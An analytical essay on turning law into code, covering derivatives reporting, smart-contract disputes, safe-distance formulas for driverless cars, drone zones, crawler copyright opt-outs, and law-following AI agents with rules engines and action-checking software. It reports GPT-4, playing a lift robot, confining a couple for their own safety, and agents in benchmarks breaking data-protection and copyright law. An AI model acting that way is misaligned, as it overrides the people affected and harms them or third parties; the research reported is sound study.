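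The shared ISDA code also does not determine which of a firm's companies and trades the rules cover, an important legal question. Each firm interviewed had to write its own logic for this. The code therefore helps mainly with what to report, once a firm has worked out that it must report.

Some official bodies are now taking part. Strate, South Africa's only licensed repository for derivatives reports, plans to publish the country's reporting rules as ISDA code before reporting begins. The Ontario Securities Commission is working with ISDA to turn revisions to a Canadian technical manual into code in time for testing in April 2027. This work is closer to the original idea of rules as code than most of the government pilots were. ISDA is also developing AI agents to convert rule changes into code, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026).

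### When the text and the code disagree

Suppose the programmer of the late-delivery contract types 0.05 instead of 0.005. For a 12-day delay, the program calculates 60%, applies the 10% cap and pays the buyer £20,000. Under the contract's text, the buyer is owed only £12,000. Can the seller recover the extra £8,000?

The Law Commission of England and Wales considered such problems in its 2021 advice to the government, *Smart legal contracts*. It concluded that existing English contract law could deal with them without new legislation, though courts might have to develop some principles further. It advised parties to state whether the text or the code prevails, and who bears the risk of bugs and faulty data. The seller has a simple claim for £8,000 if the text prevails, but would otherwise have to persuade a court to correct the code on the grounds that both sides had meant 0.5%.

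Sometimes the code itself contains the terms, and a court has to interpret it. The Law Commission proposed asking what the code would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. This is a sensible extension of the test for ordinary contracts. Under this test, what the program did doesn't necessarily determine what the parties agreed. If it did, a malfunction could never cause a breach of contract.

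In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's courts dealt with automated trades that had gone wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade ether for bitcoin on it. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked enough market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with very few orders. Quoine's software then closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at B2C2's fallback price. They paid roughly 250 times the market rate, which was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

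Quoine's terms said that completed trades were irreversible. Its main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. But two programs had made these trades while nobody was watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades. The majority found that the programmer had chosen 10 bitcoin as a precaution and had not expected to exploit anyone's mistake. It also found that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, because they had only assumed that the exchange would work properly. B2C2 therefore won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have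 seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Lord Mance's test seems better suited to automated trading, because a programmer usually writes the code before the mistake happens and so can hardly know about it. The majority's test may also favour a programmer who never thought about a market failure over one who foresaw it. That test depends on the programs being deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. If a system had learned its prices from data, its programmer might never have considered a price of 10 bitcoin.

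*Algorithmic Contracts* (Scholz, 2017) proposes treating some algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them. The company is then bound because it authorised the algorithm to make contracts or later ratified what the algorithm did. This explains why B2C2 and the customers had contracts, but does not by itself determine whose knowledge matters when there is a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing to attach contracts to AI agents so that software can check each action against them.

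The European Union has regulated the code more directly. Article 36 of its Data Act covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, such as a tractor manufacturer's agreement to send machine data to a repair firm. It applies to vendors of these programs and to businesses that deploy them for others. According to Taylor Wessing, the requirements include access controls, archives of the code and transactions, a safe way to stop the program, and consistency with the underlying agreement. A way to stop the program would be useful in a case like Quoine's, although many people chose blockchains because nobody could intervene. Article 36 does not settle which version binds the parties if the code and the agreement differ.

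In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) discussed the deletion in June. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the Parliament would follow. Article 36 remains law unless those negotiations lead to its repeal.

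### Consent and its limits

Private code is easier to justify than public code mainly because the parties consent to it. The machine's buyer and seller can accept a crude measure of delay because they chose it and could reflect the risk in the price. If it works badly, they can renegotiate or trade with someone else. They can also make the code the binding version, which the OECD rules out for statutes. A family refused tax relief because of the £200 hardship figure in the invented tax act never agreed to that figure and cannot go to another tax office.

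This justification only partly applies to the ISDA system. Banks choose whether to use the code, but it implements an interpretation of public rules that they cannot change. ISDA expects a shared interpretation to reduce the risk of penalties, and regulators have full access to the code. A shared mistake would nevertheless be harder to notice, because the banks' reports would be consistent with each other. When banks interpret a rule separately, inconsistent reports can alert a regulator that some of them have misread it.

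Consent means much less in consumer contracts. Few people read standard terms, hardly any can negotiate them, and code is even harder for most people to read. Suppose a car loan includes a program that disables the engine when a £240 payment is three days late. A borrower clicks "accept", and a fault at the bank later delays a payment by three days. In the United Kingdom, a consumer contract's written terms must be in plain and intelligible language, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. Terms written only in code would probably not count as plain and intelligible, and a court might well find the engine lock unfair.

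But the borrower needs the car to get to work tomorrow. Without the program, the lender would have to contact the borrower or start a legal process before taking the car, and the borrower could explain about the bank. The program takes the car first and leaves the borrower to bring the dispute, perhaps over a single payment. The buyer and seller of the £200,000 machine accepted a similar shift when they let a program pay out the deposit, but they could afford lawyers and could have refused. A car lender could avoid much of the harm by having staff contact the borrower before the program disables the engine.

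## Rules already addressed to vehicles, drones and web crawlers

A self-driving car has to obey rules that legislators wrote for human drivers, whereas two firms can choose a contract term that suits the computer. Public law also binds people who fly drones or run web crawlers, the programs that download web pages automatically. In all three fields, machines already receive part of the law as formulas or data.

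### Keeping a safe distance

German law requires drivers to stay far enough back that they can generally stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. The rule contains no number, so an engineer has to work one out before a self-driving car can comply.

Suppose the car is travelling at speed v and takes a time t to react. It covers v·t before it starts to brake and then, braking at a constant rate a, another v²/(2a) before it stops. The leading car, travelling at speed u and braking at rate b, stops after u²/(2b). The gap has to make up the difference:

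d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

If both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel. A machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds then needs a gap of 9 m. Britain's Highway Code advises human drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 m at this speed. In Germany, a human driver who followed another car at 9 m at this speed would normally get a two-month driving ban.

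Other assumptions give very different distances at the same speed:

| Reaction time | Own braking | Leading car's braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 28 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 65 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 2 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |

The statute doesn't specify which of these rows applies, so an engineer who picks one is deciding whether the law requires a car to allow for worn tyres, or for a leading car with better brakes. Those are questions of legal interpretation, even if they look like settings in a configuration file. It is reasonable to argue that machines should be allowed to drive closer, since the two-second rule allows for people's slow and variable reactions. But 9 m leaves no margin if a sensor detects the braking late, or if the leading car hits something and stops faster than its brakes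 could stop it. An engineer who uses this formula has decided that a driver need not allow for such a collision.

CRLP describes coded law as a series of layers. Each agency or firm adds a layer of assumptions that are more open to challenge in court than those in the layer before. The values of t, a and b belong to one of the outer layers. Lawmakers can also set the gap between vehicles themselves. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 m. At the same speed, the formula gives 5 m if both vehicles brake equally and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds.

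The formula can even get the physics wrong, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s², is behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, which can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a gap of about 15 m, but the car would then hit the lorry while both were still moving. It needs about 19 m. Mistakes like this are a good reason to prove such formulas correct, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) mentions a team that used a theorem prover to do so for the German safe-distance rule. Such a proof shows that cars keeping the distance will not collide if its assumptions hold.

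### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A car has to keep its distance throughout the journey, so the rule needs a language that can describe time. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In simplified form, the safe-distance rule is:

```
always ( precedes(other, own) -> gap(own, other) > d )
```

The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be too". Taken literally, this formula puts a driver in breach as soon as another driver cuts in. A fairer version would excuse a driver who restores the gap within, say, three seconds. Metric temporal logic can express this by putting time limits on its operators, though the three seconds is another number that isn't in the statute. Signal temporal logic also measures by how much a car satisfies or breaks a rule, so a planner can distinguish a gap 1 m too short from one 20 m too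 short.

Researchers have used these temporal logics to formalise German rules for motorways, dual carriageways and intersections, as well as rules at sea, according to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024). Most of the resulting formulas begin with "always". *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) notes that traffic rules usually depend on the positions of road users, because people can judge position reliably but cannot compare speeds accurately. A rule about which car reached the junction first is therefore fairly easy to encode. A rule about safe distance is harder to encode because the law leaves the driver to estimate a quantity.

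A car can use the finished formula to reject unlawful plans before it carries them out, or a monitor can check the car's movements afterwards. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model makes driving decisions, takes the first approach. It applies the traffic rules in a separate verification step instead of putting them in the model's prompt, where the model might misread them. One of its examples is the German safe-distance rule, with reaction time as a parameter. Separating the check from the model is sensible, but the check's reliability depends on the values chosen for parameters such as reaction time.

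#### Translating the rules with language models

Writing traffic rules as logic formulas by hand is slow. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn German rules and parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into metric temporal logic.

In a later test, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) took 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. A car programmed only not to cross the line would lack most of these rules. For example, a driver may not cross it to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence, but a properly stowed load may stick out over it if this avoids endangering traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic.

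When asked to translate each rule into Prolog, GPT-4.1 got 12 right from the plain text with 19 worked examples, and 11 when the text was first rewritten in more regular English. It got 15 right with a prompt that made it identify who does what and describe the road scene before writing any code. Compared with the plain-text result, this prompt fixed four translations and broke one. With so few rules, that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 was also well behind the best models by the time the results appeared.

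The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One rule concerns a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left, but the plain prompt produced code for a lane where traffic does both. Another rule forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and all three methods failed to connect the narrow lane to the ban. Rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in "until". Where the law required a safe distance, the model often wrote `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without a number. Zin and colleagues rightly regard this as faithful to the text, but someone still has to choose values for t, a and b before a car can use the rule.

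#### Finding the rule that applies

An automated car also needs a way to identify which provisions apply to the road in front of it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labels each with the road and traffic features it mentions, from a list of 227. A provision applies only when all its labels match the scene. Without further training, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. For example, it would add "intersection" to a provision that mentioned "traffic lights", because the two usually go together. After the researchers trained a short set of extra inputs for each label, 76% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it still found 95% of the correct ones.

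The model then listed what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. It scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with at most 0.39 for the other methods. These scores measure the overlap in words between the model's lists and lists written by people, which is a weak test of legal accuracy because "give way to traffic from the left" and "give way to traffic from the right" differ by only one word.

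The team also installed its system in real cars to monitor them. Twenty self-driving systems from research institutions drove 15 test scenarios on real roads, with simulated traffic around them. Of these systems, 85% illegally crossed lane markings such as double yellow lines. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians.

The scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so these figures are weak evidence of how often robotaxis break the law in ordinary traffic. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is encouraging for regulators who want to check vehicles on the road. The test shows that formalised rules can help to catch violations, but it does not show whether they would prevent them, because it did not compare cars that had the coded rules with cars that lacked them.

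### Digital traffic orders

A car's software needs local traffic rules as well as national law. In Britain, local authorities set speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets through legal documents called traffic regulation orders, most of them on paper. A *digital traffic regulation order*, or D-TRO, holds the same restrictions as data, for example a stretch of road, a limit of 20 mph and the hours when it applies. A car's software can request the records for its route and adjust its speed or choose another road.

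The British government runs a central store of digital traffic regulation orders (D-TROs) that anyone can use free of charge. Its guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), describes a D-TRO as an extract from the legal order and "not a legal document". The guidance lists automated vehicles and satnavs among the expected users.

Coverage has been the main worry. Moran (2025), in *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, reports that transport firms and motoring organisations asked ministers in July 2025 for a firm national deadline, arguing that automated vehicles could not operate safely and legally without the data. Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets ministers require authorities to provide this data, so the duty depends on further regulations. The section came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except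 sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The technical specification, the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, likewise makes publication compulsory in England only once the necessary legislation is in force.

Because the data are only an extract, they can differ from the law. Suppose a council lowers a limit from 40 to 30 mph on 1 June but uploads the change on 8 June. A car that relies on the data alone will speed for a week. A car that also reads road signs with a camera can take the lower limit when the sign and the data disagree. If they disagree about the direction of a one-way street, the car has no easy option except to avoid the street. An authority that wants driverless cars to use its data therefore has to keep the data as current as its signs, which is more work than digitising old orders once.

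### Drone zones

Drone rules are easier to put into machine-readable form, because most flight restrictions apply to a volume of airspace for a period of time. Article 15 of EU Regulation 2019/947 lets member states set up geographical zones where they ban drones, require permission or impose other conditions. States that do so must publish the zones and their periods of validity in a common digital format.

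Suppose a hypothetical zone around a hospital helipad bans drones from 08:00 to 20:00 within a radius of 500 m, from the ground up to 120 m. The ban applies to a drone 430 m from the centre at a height of 60 m at 14:00, but not at 21:00. Software only has to compare the drone's distance from the centre, its height and the time with their limits. If the zone instead allows flights "with the hospital's consent", the software can display those words to the pilot, but it cannot determine from the drone's position whether the hospital has agreed.

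A companion regulation requires several classes of drone to have *geo-awareness*, the ability to load the zone data and warn the pilot of a possible breach, but it does not require the drone to stop. The operator is responsible for loading up-to-date data, so a drone with last month's file may give no warning about a zone created yesterday.

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to equip them with *geofencing* software that prevented them from taking off in or entering certain areas, such as those around major airports. In January 2025 the company switched from its own map of the United States to data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and replaced its no-fly zones there with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It had already made similar changes in much of Europe. DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the operator, and the FAA did not require manufacturers to block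 flights.

DJI's old system of blocking flights had drawbacks. Its zones did not always match the official ones, and a pilot with government permission to fly still had to ask DJI, a private company, to unlock the drone. For a rescue team, that delay could matter more than the risk the block was meant to prevent. But a warning does little to stop a careless pilot. A few days before DJI announced the switch to warnings, a small drone punctured the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, in airspace temporarily closed to drones. A block would have helped only if the drone had received data about the closure in time.

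A better compromise might be to block flights in the few places where a collision could kill many people, such as a runway approach, and let authorised pilots override the block quickly. Elsewhere a warning seems enough, especially where the official data may be out of date.

### Copyright reservations for crawlers

Under European copyright law, the form of a rightholder's notice can determine whether it has legal effect. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of works to obtain information, on anything the user can lawfully access. Rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Germany's version, section 44b of its Copyright Act, is stricter because a reservation for a work available online is effective only if it is machine-readable.

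The traditional signal to crawlers is a file called robots.txt, which a website keeps at a standard address:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

A website owner can use a robots.txt file to ask a named crawler to stay out of a folder. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips the folder, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. The file also does not distinguish between purposes, so a photographer who wants to appear in search results but not in AI training data has to know which crawlers each company uses for each purpose.

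#### The Hamburg rulings

*Kneschke v LAION* concerns a photograph whose only reservation of rights was in ordinary prose. LAION, a German non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. In the second half of 2021, its software downloaded a preview of Robert Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website to check whether the description matched the image. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

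According to the first judgment, published by Dalloz Actualité (2024), Kneschke argued that text is machine-readable if people can read it in print. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled against him in September 2024 on another ground, finding that LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot opt out of. Pesch (2025) records in *The case of LAION* that the court regarded the free dataset as non-commercial even if companies later used it commercially. The court also suggested that the agency's plain-language terms might well count as machine-readable, since language models can process ordinary text.

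In December 2025, the appeal court disagreed about the terms. According to Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own because he had used the agency to sell his pictures, but it lacked the required form. The copying was therefore lawful under both section 44b and the research exception.

The appeal court in *Kneschke v LAION* expected more of a "machine-readable" text than writers on coded law usually do. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) translates the court's test as requiring that a machine be able to interpret the reservation of rights, so that an automated process leaves the content out. This test is closer to what "machine-consumable" means. The court also judged the wording by the technology of late 2021, and Kneschke could not show that a machine of that time would have understood it.

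The same sentence can therefore gain legal force without anyone changing it. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* reads the judgment as leaving room for plain language to count today, if current technology can interpret it reliably. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. This doubt seems justified as far as comprehension goes, because any good language model can now understand a sentence banning bots.

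As LAION argued on appeal, software must be able to locate and correctly classify a restriction, not just understand it. A crawler can easily find robots.txt, but a prohibition may be on the fifth page of a site's terms, and the crawler may reach the image through a link that bypasses those terms. The agency's wording was also unclear about what it banned, since search engines use bots too and a stock agency presumably wants customers to find its pictures. Better models help most with understanding, but they cannot recover an intention that the author never expressed.

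Courts elsewhere have set different standards for a valid reservation. Open Future describes a Dutch ruling that an automated system must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, and a Danish ruling that accepted a scraping ban in a publicly accessible web policy.

#### What remains unsettled

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has taken up Kneschke's further appeal. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives the court's own summary of the dispute. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed at the hearing on 3 September 2026 that the download was a reproduction and said that open questions of EU law would have to go to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. The court could decide for LAION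 on the research exception alone, without addressing plain language.

*Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's claim about the Gemini chatbot, may not clarify the meaning of "appropriate" either. Gauci (2025), in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, expected the case to bring that question before the Court of Justice of the European Union. But Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges to treat the questions about AI training as inadmissible. According to the Court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

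A shared vocabulary would do more to solve the practical problem than another court judgment. By December 2025, several schemes were competing. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had extended robots.txt with separate signals for AI training, AI input and search. A publishers' group had released its own version with licence and payment terms. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had drafted only two definitions, and Open Future reported that neither was close to agreement. The European Commission was consulting on a list of accepted protocols for providers of general-purpose AI models. A short official list would be less flexible than a test that changes with technology, but a photographer could follow it without guessing what software will be able to read next year.

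### The legal force of the data

The three fields suit machines for similar reasons. Each concerns a narrow subject, and most of the facts are things a computer can measure or look up, such as speed, position and time. Each becomes difficult where a person would have to judge whether a gap is sufficient, whether consent exists or what a vague prohibition covers. They differ much more in who writes the data and in what legal force it has:

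| Field | Who supplies the data or formula | What the machine does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | Usually the developer | Adjusts speed | None of its own |
| Traffic orders | Traffic authority | Adjusts speed or route | An extract from a binding order |
| Drone zones | Member state | Warns the pilot, or sometimes blocks the flight | Official notice of a legal restriction |
| Copyright | Each rightholder | Skips the work | The reservation itself |

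Only traffic orders and drone zones have an official source, where one authority can correct an error for everyone. Copyright reservations come from millions of private owners, and no register lists the valid ones. A mismatch between law and data is less of a problem for copyright reservations, though, because the machine-readable statement itself creates the legal effect. If a reservation is missing, mining the work is permitted, whereas an out-of-date traffic record misstates the law.

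Violations are also easier to detect in some fields than others. Police can measure a car's speed, and radar can sometimes find a drone, but a photographer rarely learns that a crawler has ignored a reservation of rights.

The drone rules also depend on a pilot who can read a warning and decide what to do, which is why DJI could stop blocking flights. A driverless car has no driver to warn before it brakes, and no lawyer can review each of the millions of sites a crawler visits. The developers of these systems have to decide beforehand what the machine will do when the data are missing, old or ambiguous.

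## Whether coded law makes AI agents more compliant

A drone's software applies one kind of rule to one kind of action, but an AI agent that works for a firm can come under almost any branch of law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives the example of a start-up founder who has AI agents do the market research, design the product and pitch to investors. One agent may break a website's terms by scraping it, another may copy a patented design, and a third may exaggerate sales forecasts enough to commit fraud. The agents are not legal persons, but their actions either comply with the law or break it, so Kolt calls them "de facto subjects of law".

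A hotel's staffing agent is a simpler case. Suppose a statute forbids employers from letting anyone under 18 work between 22:00 and 06:00, unless there is an emergency and no adult is available. At 17:00 the barman calls in sick, and the manager tells the agent to find cover from 18:00 to 23:30 as soon as possible. Leah is free and would cost the least, but she is 17. An adult from an agency would cost £45 more. Because an adult is available, the exception does not apply, and the agent should book the agency worker.

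The hotel could bind its agent to this rule in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the statute | Legal text, the manager's message, staff records | A booking | The agent never checks Leah's age, or misreads the exception |
| The agent calls a rules engine | Age, hours, emergency or not, adult available or not | "Prohibited", with the provision | The agent sends wrong facts, ignores the answer or never asks |
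| Separate software checks each booking | The proposed booking and the staff database | Allow or block | The rule or the record is wrong, or the agent arranges the shift another way |

Only the rules engine and the separate check need coded law. A firm can also combine the methods, and most of the systems researchers have tested use more than one.

### An agent that reads the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. They are concerned with agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the crimes and other wrongs that people commit with computers. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal action even if it served the person the agent works for, so the hotel's agent would refuse to book Leah even on the manager's direct order. O'Keefe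 and colleagues call an agent that would obey such an order an "AI henchman". They want the law to place duties directly on agents, without giving them rights, and to require some high-risk systems, especially in government, to pass a test of law-following before deployment. Hernandez Delgado (2025) summarises and criticises the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

A wider group of 32 scholars took up the idea in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which calls it "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

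*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the broader field. Researchers in this field work on making AI systems comply with legal rules. An agent building a website, for example, would respect copyright as a human designer must, whether or not copyright law applies to the agent. Researchers also borrow methods of legal interpretation for cases that no rule clearly covers, and use legal concepts as models for trust and cooperation. Much of the appeal is the legitimacy of law. Legislatures make law in public and voters can replace them, whereas a company's staff usually write the principles it trains its models on. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", since an agent can obey every law and still do harm.

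Coded law can fix the interpretation of a particular rule, but somebody still has to choose which jurisdiction's law the agent should follow before the code runs. The hotel may be in Spain, its owner in the United States and the agent's server in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues list the choice of jurisdiction among several design decisions, along with which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, and whether to settle for a high probability of compliance or require a formal guarantee.

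In 2025 agents often broke the law even when nobody asked them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 60 harmless requests, reworded to make 600, covering six areas of EU law, including data protection and discrimination. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and its score depended on the settings it chose when using a software tool. Seven models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the runs that counted.

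Lichkovski and colleagues then gave the best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of the relevant EU provisions and told it to comply, which made almost no difference. The result is discouraging for agents that rely on reading the law, but it comes from a single model that is now old. The margin of error on that model's score was about nine percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also discarded runs in which a model did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category.

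*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents would look up a fact that decides whether an action is legal. The agents chose pictures for web pages, merchandise and investor presentations from a set of 200, half of them public-domain US government photographs and half from a commercial picture library. The researchers matched the two halves so closely that only a copyright notice in each file's metadata showed which pictures an agent could lawfully use. A suitable public-domain picture was always available.

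The 11 models tested, the newest from December 2025, sometimes chose copyrighted pictures. When the request did not mention copyright, they did so about as often as people without legal training. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced violations, but people given the same reminder chose copyrighted pictures far less often than the models did. Some open-weight models chose them more often when the user was in a hurry or told them not to worry about licences.

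Coding the rule in this test would take about one line, so interpretation was not the main difficulty. That line would help an agent only if it then opened the metadata. Software that read the notice itself and rejected copyrighted pictures would have prevented every violation in the test.

### Getting models to read a rule the same way

An agent with all the facts can still interpret a rule oddly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 playing a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a person come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby, apparently unaware that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, but later let them out, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than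 good.

He and colleagues then studied such differences of interpretation on a large scale. They took 56 principles from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, and rewrote each as a rule for a chatbot's replies. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, including one that required a reply to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the figure exceeded 85%. Developers use verdicts like these to train models, so disagreement between judges can lead the trained models to behave inconsistently.

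The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who answer y. With 12 judges, D is 0 if all say yes, 1 if they split six to six, and about 0.41 if one dissents.

In one experiment, He and colleagues told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tested 12 methods, modelled on those of American courts, on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. One method was based on the rule's wording, another on its purpose, and the other ten on narrower conventions for reading statutes. For every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models were given no method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

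The other experiment changed the rules and used only one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which considered each conversation under all 12 methods. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that brought the 12 verdicts closer together. They tested the results on the same 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of the rewriting process:

| Rule, in short | Entropy before | Entropy after |
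|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions. For overall threats to humanity, one dissenting verdict out of 12 in every conversation would produce the first figure, while one dissent in only about 8% of conversations would produce the second.

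Some of the improvement probably comes from making the rules easier to satisfy. The original torture rule requires a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A reply about cooking pasta clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions of this rule differ subtly. The results also show one model becoming more consistent with itself, which is weaker evidence than agreement between different models.

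As with the Australian coders, consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Entropy would be zero even if all 12 verdicts wrongly treated a sick barman as an emergency that allows Leah to work late. He and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee the result the rule-maker intended. They also worked with vague company principles and chatbot replies, not with statutes and agents' actions. The measure could still help drafters find words in a bill that different models read differently, while the legislature can still change them.

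### An agent that calls a rules engine

With a rules engine, the hotel's agent no longer has to work out how the prohibition and its exception fit together. It sends the engine Leah's age and the hours of the shift, and reports that there is no emergency and that an adult is available. The engine returns a result that the shift is unlawful, along with the relevant provision. But if the agent falsely reports an emergency with no adult available, the engine will apply the rule correctly and approve the shift.

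Agents can already use engines like this for tax and benefits. *OpenFisca-Japan-MCP* connects them to a coded version of Japan's tax and social security rules through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to software tools. According to its documentation, language models can do such calculations unaided, but using the engine makes the results reproducible and easier to check. The documentation also describes the results as only a guide, because the code may leave out exceptions.

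The closest thing to a test of AI models with and without coded law is *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026), a tax and benefits benchmark. Three models had to calculate 14 items, including federal income tax and food assistance, for 100 invented American households. On their own, the models came within 10% of the reference answer between 62% and 72% of the time. With access to PolicyEngine, a tax and benefits calculator, all three scored 100%.

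This result was close to inevitable because PolicyEngine also supplied the reference answers, and the scoring program scored the engine's output, not the model's final reply. If a model failed to pass on the household's details, the test software could fill them in. The 100% result therefore does not show that the models described the households correctly or reported the answer accurately. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, the current version, tests models only without tools and describes its reference answers as "not administrative truth".

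*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) leaves more of the work to the model. In one test, the model received correctly coded tax statutes and examples of encoded cases, and had to encode a new taxpayer's circumstances the same way. Models trained to reason at length did better than simpler ones when they had to interpret the statute themselves, but the simpler models did better with the correct code. Coded law may therefore remove much of the difficult reasoning and let a firm use a cheaper model, though the firm would still depend on that model to encode the facts.

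In both tests, the model was told that it had a tax question to answer. The hotel manager didn't mention age or night work, so the staffing agent has to recognize that there is a legal question before it calls the engine.

### Software that checks each action

A separate check works even if the agent doesn't consider whether a booking is legal. When the agent tries to book Leah, software intercepts the request, finds her date of birth in the staff database and compares the shift with the prohibited hours. It blocks the booking, however much of a hurry the manager is in, and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then try the agency worker, whose booking passes the check.

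The exception is harder to handle. The software might check the agency's booking system for an available adult, but no database records whether the hotel has an emergency. The safest design is probably to block the booking and let a manager claim the exception under their own name.

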